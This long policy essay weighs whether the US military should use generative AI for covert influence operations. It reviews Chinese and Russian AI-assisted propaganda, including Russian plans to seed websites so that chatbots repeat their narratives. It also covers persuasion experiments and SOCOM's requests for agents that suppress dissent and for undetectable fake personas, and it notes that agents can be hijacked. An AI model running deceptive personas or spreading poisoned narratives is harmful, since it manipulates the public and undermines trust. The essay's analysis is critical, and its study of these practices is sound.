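Graphika did find content that was almost certainly AI-generated in its much smaller set of accounts, and Harlan Report's profile picture had at one point shown a face that was probably AI-generated. The personas were still clumsy. One supposed American journalism student posted the Chinese words for "hydro bill" twice in a row. Another account founded an antiwar group on X with 25 members, 11 of them from the same set.

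The exception was a TikTok video mocking Joe Biden, which drew 1.5 million views. Harlan Report usually made its videos by recutting real American news footage and adding a short caption, so AI probably contributed little to the video's success. Other researchers, at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that Spamouflage began to engage more real Americans in mid-2023, when it targeted Trump supporters, according to *US voters targeted by Chinese influence online, researchers say*. However, views measure only reach, and many people who watched a clip about Biden's age presumably agreed with it already.

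### A forecast about China's military

In February 2024, RAND analyst Beauchamp-Mustafaga told a congressional commission that Chinese military writing showed great interest in using generative AI for influence operations, but that he had found no direct evidence the military was doing so (*Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, 2024). He thought it was only a matter of time. Generative AI would let bots write convincingly, so bot networks were likely to grow dramatically, and Beijing might have less need to pay influencers in Taiwan.

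The forecast of wider Chinese adoption has held up well. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who was working on what the company called a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described another case, in which operators asked for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. They also invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to support an influencer who criticized the United States. This fits the prediction about bots, but it suggests that real people with followings are still useful to influence campaigns.

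The documents closest to what Beauchamp-Mustafaga imagined come from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In August 2025 two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, published findings from nearly 400 pages of its internal papers. The papers describe a system that gathers social media data, profiles individuals and writes messages for personas to post, and the company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy disputed the account. If the papers are accurate, they are good evidence of capability and intent but much weaker evidence of effect. Taiwan was one of the company's targets, and in January 2024 its voters elected the presidential candidate Beijing most opposed.

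The specific prediction about China's military is harder to assess. OpenAI tied the February user to the police, and GoLaxy is a company. An army unit that ran an open model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records.

Advocates sometimes argue that Beijing would not keep paying for influence operations unless they worked. Beauchamp-Mustafaga took this argument seriously but raised the possibility that Chinese officials are wasting money on ineffective campaigns because they think Xi Jinping wants them. The Social Design Agency's spreadsheet of press clippings suggests that Moscow has a similar problem.

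### What AI companies and leaks showed in 2026

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*, OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in 2024, covered five operations, none of which had much of an audience. Some newer cases look similar. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted a self-styled expert community in Israel, which attracted relatively small audiences.

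A case from October 2026 was more serious. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America that the company named Dark Clark. The operators ran a research center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. They hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*). The six-level scale grades how far material spreads. Category 5 means that prominent people have repeated it, and only Category 6 involves a consequence such as a policy change.

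Dark Clark is decent evidence that Russian operations can still spread their content, but AI's contribution seems modest. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but the center's staff wrote much of its published material themselves. The operators mostly asked ChatGPT for help with reports to their superiors. The February and June users in China had also asked for this, and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) led with the same detail. However, OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that a Chinese operator had used more than one AI model, so the propaganda itself may come from somewhere else.

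Russia has also begun to target search engines and chatbots. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, reviewed 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, which planned Wikipedia-style websites to feed these systems its version of events. In a planning document for Germany, the agency claimed 200,000 web pages and set a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month. If this worked, it would partly solve the problem of reach, because people could get the agency's answers from a chatbot without visiting its websites. However, the German figure is self-reported and measures output rather than influence. A similar plan for Armenia preceded the June 2026 election, which Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a target of Russian false stories, won decisively. Nobody has measured whether he would have won by more without them.

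These cases are a biased sample, because the public record contains only operations that somebody caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026), an essay for King's College London, points out that a careful operator would avoid hosted services like ChatGPT and run an open model locally. Takedowns also reduce the engagement figures. Nobody knows how many Americans the 4,789 Facebook accounts would have reached if Meta had not removed them. So the record doesn't prove that rivals' AI propaganda is harmless. But advocates who claim a large effect still need evidence of one, and they can't cite campaigns that nobody has detected.

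### Experiments on persuasion

The best evidence that AI can change opinions comes from experiments in which people talk with a chatbot. Lin and colleagues, in Nature in 2025, randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to chatbots that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect found in earlier studies of video advertisements. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. Opposition voters in those countries shifted by around 10 points.

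Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in Science the same year, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation with a model changed opinions roughly 40 to 50 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent.

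These large, careful studies support the premise that AI can make influence work better. Olejnik stresses that the persuasion came from the amount of factual-sounding information, which accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect in the Science study. Chatbots that had to avoid facts were less persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little, which should make advocates expect less from precisely personalized messages. This finding does not refute Yayboke's argument about targeting, which concerns whom a message reaches and when, because researchers arrange both in an experiment.

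The military says it will tell the truth, and experiments give mixed results on how accuracy relates to persuasion. In the experiments published in Science, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But Lin and colleagues found that misleading people brought no substantial gain in persuasiveness. A truthful chatbot can apparently persuade quite well, but someone would have to check many claims in a foreign language.

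### From a paid conversation to a glimpsed post

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and they spent several minutes reading and answering arguments. Someone who sees a post from an unknown account can simply scroll past it. Suppose American posts reach 100,000 people in a foreign port city, and one in a hundred has a real conversation with the AI persona behind them. If those thousand people shift by 10 points, as in Poland, the average change among everyone reached is a tenth of a point. Even that estimate is probably too high, because people who argue with strangers online are not typical.

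The audience that US planners care about most would be even harder to persuade. Lin's chatbots talked to voters about candidates in their own elections, but an American persona would be speaking for a foreign and perhaps enemy government to someone in Russia or China. Censors may watch or block the platform, and replying could be risky. The authorities can also delete the account and publish their own version of events. Neither Lin's study nor Hackenburg's tested conditions like these. They also measured attitudes and voting intentions through surveys, whereas a commander usually wants behavior, such as desertion, which is much harder to bring about.

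AI conversations are cheap, so even a tiny average effect may be worth having, and Olejnik thinks AI could decide close elections. But a tenth of a point is worth much less to a commander who needs a particular garrison to surrender. The experimental results probably apply best to people who choose to talk, such as soldiers who write to a surrender hotline or students who put questions to an openly American chatbot. A program for those people would be very different from a network of covert personas.

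### What follows for the American case

The DC Weekly result is encouraging for a psychological operations team that is short of writers, especially since the site used a model that is now badly out of date. Finding an audience is harder. Covert American accounts have also struggled with this, and better drafting software will not stop Chinese censors from removing posts.

The claim of urgency is more doubtful. Rivals are using more AI every year, and Dark Clark suggests that some of their operations now spread further than the ones OpenAI caught in 2024. But both Dark Clark and the yacht story depended on a convincing fake and on real people sharing it. A country worried about falling behind might learn more by studying those methods than by counting its rivals' bots.

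Even if the threat is serious, how to respond to it is an open question. Rid favors sober exposure combined with seizing domains and shutting down accounts, and he thinks Western governments are good at this. But CeMAS (2024), a German research center, found Doppelgänger still running two years after its exposure, and Pamment and Tsurtsumia concluded that the Social Design Agency had turned countermeasures to its own advantage. Advocates can fairly say that defense alone has not stopped the Russians. They would still need to show that American propaganda aimed at Russians or Chinese would stop them, which none of the campaigns or experiments here tested.

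American use of AI in influence operations could make matters worse. The Chinese military writers whom Beauchamp-Mustafaga read widely believed that the United States was already building or using AI propaganda against their government. They often cited American operations to justify China's own, which is nearly the same argument American advocates make about China. He recommended an independent assessment of whether US information efforts do more good than harm, including whether an operation against one adversary provokes another.

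## What the US military has requested and done, and the objections

Whether the US can use AI for influence lawfully, and without harming itself more than its rivals, depends on what the military plans to do with it. In August 2025, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* described a list of technologies that SOCOM hoped to buy over the next five to seven years. The list included cameras, sensors, directed energy weapons, and AI agents for MISO that would "increase the scale of influence operations".

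The agents would collect posts from the internet, analyze them and reply in line with the military's objectives. They would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material for friendly accounts to cite. SOCOM said it wanted them because online conversation moves too fast for its people to keep up. It also wanted to rehearse campaigns on simulated audiences, up to models of entire societies, a much more ambitious version of the chatbot audience that RAND's experts suggested.

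In the most contentious passage, SOCOM wanted software that could access the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to discredit its messages, and use that information to write messages aimed at them. Reading a public profile is ordinary research, but accessing someone's "systems" could mean hacking. The word "suppress" is just as vague and could mean answering an argument well, burying it under thousands of posts, or getting a platform to remove it.

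SOCOM spokesman Dan Lessard told The Intercept that the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities" under rules that require human oversight and decision-making. He said its online MISO follows US law and policy and does not target the American public. But he was describing general rules, and it is hard to see how a person could approve each message from a system meant to influence audiences "in real time".

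SOCOM was interested in AI before most of the campaigns that advocates now cite to justify that interest. Its commander said in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, that information operations would need AI tools. In 2023 the command asked for deepfake technology. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) reports that SOCOM's most secretive component, the Joint Special Operations Command, then wanted fictitious people with ID-quality photographs and selfie videos that would get past social media platforms' detection. The stated purpose was to gather information from online forums, which is closer to spying than to persuasion.

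### What came of the requests

Much of what military commands ask for never arrives, and by early December 2026 no contract for the system of propaganda agents had come to light. The closest public procurement activity was for other purposes. In December 2025, USSOCOM (2025) asked companies for information about modular AI agents for special operations in general, a form of market research that doesn't commit it to buy anything. Aptima, a contractor, announced an award to study whether AI could track how narratives spread and how audiences respond to them. The award was for analysis and covered only a feasibility demonstration. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reported a larger deal in October 2026, worth up to $7.5 million, for software that drafts military campaign plans. Psychological operations soldiers have also tested experimental AI systems in an exercise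 at Fort Polk, Louisiana, according to Soldier Systems' *The Invisible Front*.

Another 2026 project involves military deception aimed at sensors and the software behind them, rather than propaganda. Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026) described a device weighing under two pounds that would imitate the phone signals of at least two invented people. Enemies can use phone metadata to map a base or notice that a unit is preparing to leave, and the decoys would give them false routines to study. The invented people would not express opinions for anyone to read, so objections to misleading the public hardly apply.

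The military appears to be using language models for influence already. A defense official told The Intercept (2026) that La Tilde, a website for Latin American readers, is a messaging platform for SOCOM's regional command for Central and South America. The same official said that a language model generated much of the writing, according to The Context's *The Pentagon's AI Propaganda Machine* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The site mixes personal finance guides with praise for US military operations. US Southern Command, the wider military headquarters for the region, denied funding, operating or having any official association with the site, according to a summary on Puresource News. The denial does not mention the special operations command that the official named. Even if the official is right, a website with machine-written articles is much simpler than agents that argue with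 strangers, and nothing public ties La Tilde to the 2025 document.

### The record before generative AI

Around 2008, SOCOM started a set of foreign-language news sites called the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. Congress ended its funding in 2014, but many of the sites continued under new names, sponsored by US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military headquarters for the Middle East.

In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika published *Unheard Voice*, a study of well over 100 pro-American accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for manipulation. The accounts had AI-generated profile photos, posed as independent media and posted in coordination. Some shared links to the CENTCOM sites, and a few spread wild rumors, such as that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran without their organs. The American campaign used fake faces, as Spamouflage did, and was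 about as ineffective. The average tweet received about half a like, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had secretly run a campaign during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X used in the campaign. The posts called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization had judged it safe and effective. The campaign began in 2020 and later spread to Muslim audiences elsewhere, with the message that the vaccine might contain pork. According to The Intercept, General Jonathan Braga, who then led special operations in the Pacific, had pressed Washington to let the military fight back against China this way.

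It is unclear how many Filipinos the posts dissuaded, if any. But Sinovac's was the first vaccine to reach the Philippines, so better technology that made the campaign more persuasive would have left more people unprotected.

### What changed after 2022

A month after *Unheard Voice* appeared in 2022, the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense for policy, had told military commands to review their online influence work. DiResta, a co-author of that study who is now at Georgetown University, writes in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) that officials feared fake personas could damage American credibility even when the messages were true. After the Reuters report, the Pentagon admitted missteps in a letter to the Philippine government and said it had since improved oversight. It has not published the review, so outsiders have to judge the new rules by what the military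 does on its websites.

DiResta traced seven newer sites, in languages from Farsi to Tagalog, that share code with one another. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran the original 2008 sites, was buying Google ads for all seven. This is strong evidence of a link, though it doesn't prove who directs the sites. The newer sites are promoted through paid advertising and don't seem to use fake personas. Their posts on X have had more than 67 million views.

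Most of those views went to Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America that has since closed. Its 227 Spanish-language tweets drew over 56 million views, while 135 tweets from its English account, with similar content and apparently no paid promotion, drew 2,426. This is awkward for advocates of AI because the old covert accounts failed for lack of an audience, and paid advertising solved that problem without AI agents.

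Disclosure also got weaker. The older sites named CENTCOM, but the newer ones disclose only that the US government funds them, on an "About" page that few readers will open. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) found no disclosure on the Instagram accounts of two of them, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News. Experts told The Intercept that an Al-Fassel newscaster who almost never blinked was probably AI-generated.

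### The law

Congress has given the military fairly clear permission to conduct influence operations in secret. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 affirmed that the Secretary of Defense may conduct operations in the information environment, including clandestine ones, to defend the United States, its allies and its interests. It also classed the clandestine operations as "traditional military activities", which exempts them from the written presidential finding and the report to the intelligence committees that covert action normally requires. Instead, the Pentagon briefs the congressional defense committees on its clandestine information operations every quarter.

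A separate statute bars the department from spending money on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorizes it. In 2013, Congress loosened a restriction on the State Department and civilian broadcasters, a change sometimes described as lifting the ban on domestic propaganda, but the military's restriction remains.

The ban on targeting domestic audiences is easier to apply to leaflets than to websites. It depends on whom the military is trying to reach, so a post meant for Yemen does not become illegal just because an American sees it. The ban is harder to apply to an AI agent that replies to people, because the agent chooses its audience one account at a time, and an account that posts in Spanish about Venezuela may belong to someone in Miami.

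Advocates therefore have good grounds for saying that the US can lawfully run secret influence operations abroad. An operation that is legal under American law can still break the host country's laws or a platform's rules, and the 2022 accounts did break platform rules.

### Credibility and truthful content

Critics argue that exposure harms the US more than Russia because the US asks people to believe what it says. Daniel Byman, a security scholar at Georgetown, told The Intercept that much of the government needs the public to trust that its information is truthful, while other parts have the job of deceiving. He worried about accusations of hypocrisy abroad and about Americans' trust in their own government.

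Advocates reply that the military can tell the truth, and Entorno Diario suggests that it mostly can. DiResta checked 42 of its articles and found one major factual error, in which the outlet confused two criminal groups that share the name "Gulf". The outlet tried to influence readers by selecting what to report. About 70 percent of the articles she recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to show Chinese activity in the region in a good light. One linked the murder of a woman in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, on the grounds that the victim had to go to a hospital farther away.

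Al-Fassel's reporting was less careful. The site described Yemen's Houthi movement as "crippled" a day before the Houthis fired cruise missiles at Israel. It also quoted energy analyst Umud Shokri, who told The Intercept that he had never spoken to the site and did not know it was linked to the US government.

Even when the facts are accurate, readers may not know who is publishing them. Users on X asked the chatbot Grok about 31 times whether Entorno Diario's posts were true. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed the claims but never mentioned that the US government funded the site. One reader decided that Al-Fassel was "Zionist". Readers who later learn the real sponsor may well discount the true articles along with the slanted ones, which the Pentagon itself worried about in 2022. Truthful content reduces the damage from exposure. Clearly naming the sponsor would remove most of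 the remaining damage, but it would also drive away readers who distrust Americans.

### Americans in the audience

Content the military made for foreign audiences has already reached Americans in small ways. The Intercept found that a user of FreeRepublic, a conservative American message board, shared an Al-Fassel story the day it came out. Articles on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, also cite Al-Fassel, so Americans who read them may absorb a military message without seeing where it came from.

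SOCOM replies that it does not target Americans, which is plausible for the websites. Entorno Diario's tiny English readership suggests that nobody paid to promote it in English. The English pages of Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News carry a British language code, a practice that a scholar of the older sites attributed to SOCOM's wish not to appear to address Americans. The 2023 strategy's promise to manage the risk is reasonable for content like this.

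Software that profiles critics could end up targeting Americans. The people who did most to discredit CENTCOM's accounts in 2022 worked at an American university and an American company, and a system built to find people who undermine a message and send them persuasive material would have found them. SOCOM would need a reliable way to exclude Americans before the software collected anything, but an account's language and stated location are poor guides to nationality.

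### Harm to foreign civilians

Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers wrongly expected a raid by helicopter on Wednesday instead of by boat on Tuesday. Most critics would probably agree. The laws of war have long permitted ruses against enemy forces. The vaccine campaign, however, targeted civilians in an allied country and concerned their own health.

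The usual safeguard is human approval. The U.S. Army's *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class* quotes the rule for public affairs, that nothing leaves the newsroom without someone's personal sign-off. The rule suits a newsroom, but it would be harder to apply to an automated influence campaign. If a system of agents drafted 5,000 replies a day and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the review would take about 42 hours, or six full-time reviewers fluent in the audience's language. A unit could approve the campaign as a whole instead, but then nobody would check the individual replies before people read them.

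Approval also failed in the Philippines, where people wrote the posts and senior officers backed them, so volume was not the cause. Enforcing a ban on content that endangers civilians, like the one Yayboke proposes, would have stopped the campaign. A veto for health officials or the ambassador might have stopped it too. "Approval by default" would make either check easier to skip.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that outsiders can hijack agents, which adds the risk that a military system will publish material its operators never intended.

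### Escalation and the norm against deception

In August 2026, SOCOM's leader, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned at a conference in Honolulu that deepfakes have become so good that people outside his staff could not have recognized his staff's prank deepfakes as fake. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* put the danger of a large war in its headline, but it quoted Bradley making a narrower claim. He said that doubt about what is true would make it harder for the US to "generate that unity of effort" it needs to deter or defend against an attack. If allies cannot agree on whether a video of an attack is real, they will hesitate, and an aggressor who expects this has more reason to attack.

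Bradley was talking about adversaries, but American fakes would add to the same doubt. During a standoff, Beijing might mistake a post by a US-run persona for a real officer's view or a sign of real unrest. Agents that answer within seconds would leave little time to correct the mistake. This is plausible, but there is no known case of it.

Critics also say that the US is weakening a norm it relies on. In 2023 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly warned about deepfakes, and in January 2024 the State Department announced an international framework against foreign information manipulation. The request for undetectable fake people became public that October. Khlaaf told The Intercept that American use would embolden other militaries, and that such technology has no legitimate use except deception. The decoy phones partly answer these objections,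 since deceiving an enemy's sensors is legitimate, but that reasoning doesn't justify fake people on social media.

Advocates reply that US restraint has not led other countries to hold back. William Marcellino, a RAND behavioral scientist, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably "requires AI at-scale responses". The Modern War Institute's *Persuade, Change, and Influence with AI* warns that unchecked Russian and Chinese campaigns could erode trust in democratic institutions, and Wasickanin says adversaries are already outmaneuvering the US. The advocates are right that Moscow and Beijing will not follow an American example, but the US invokes the norm mainly to persuade third countries to expel Russian operators or take down Chinese accounts. The Philippine government now has a reason to ask Washington about American operators and accounts.

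### Defense, exposure and open broadcasting

The government can respond to rivals without covert AI personas by finding and exposing foreign campaigns, warning the people they target, and broadcasting under its own name. In Honolulu, Bradley himself recommended exposure, calling "early credible illumination" a critical advantage. *Unheard Voice* contains some evidence for openness, because the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared their link to the US military.

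The US has cut back much of this work. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department closed its own office for countering foreign information manipulation that April. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which served the Director of National Intelligence, no longer exists either. The official said that analysts elsewhere in government have learned that the subject will not help their careers, and that "we are largely flying blind". The administration has also gutted Voice of America, while the Pentagon's news sites have kept publishing.

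An advocate could argue that psychological operations matter more now because the cuts left few other defenses against foreign propaganda. But soldiers who may address only foreign audiences cannot take over the FBI's job of detecting a Russian campaign in Ohio and warning the people it targets. The cuts also weaken the claim that defense has been tried and proved inadequate, at least for the period since 2025. If Russian and Chinese propaganda is as dangerous as advocates say, restoring the offices that were cut would help counter it with little of the legal or moral risk of AI personas.

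Military websites may survive for a less strategic reason. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser who works at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told The Intercept that their cost is a "rounding error" in the defense budget, and that commanders can point to them when someone asks what they are doing about Iran. In 2025 he said that AI tends to make American campaigns "stupider", but by April 2026 he thought the US could learn from Iran, whose quickly made AI content had attracted attention online that the Pentagon's imitation news sites had not.
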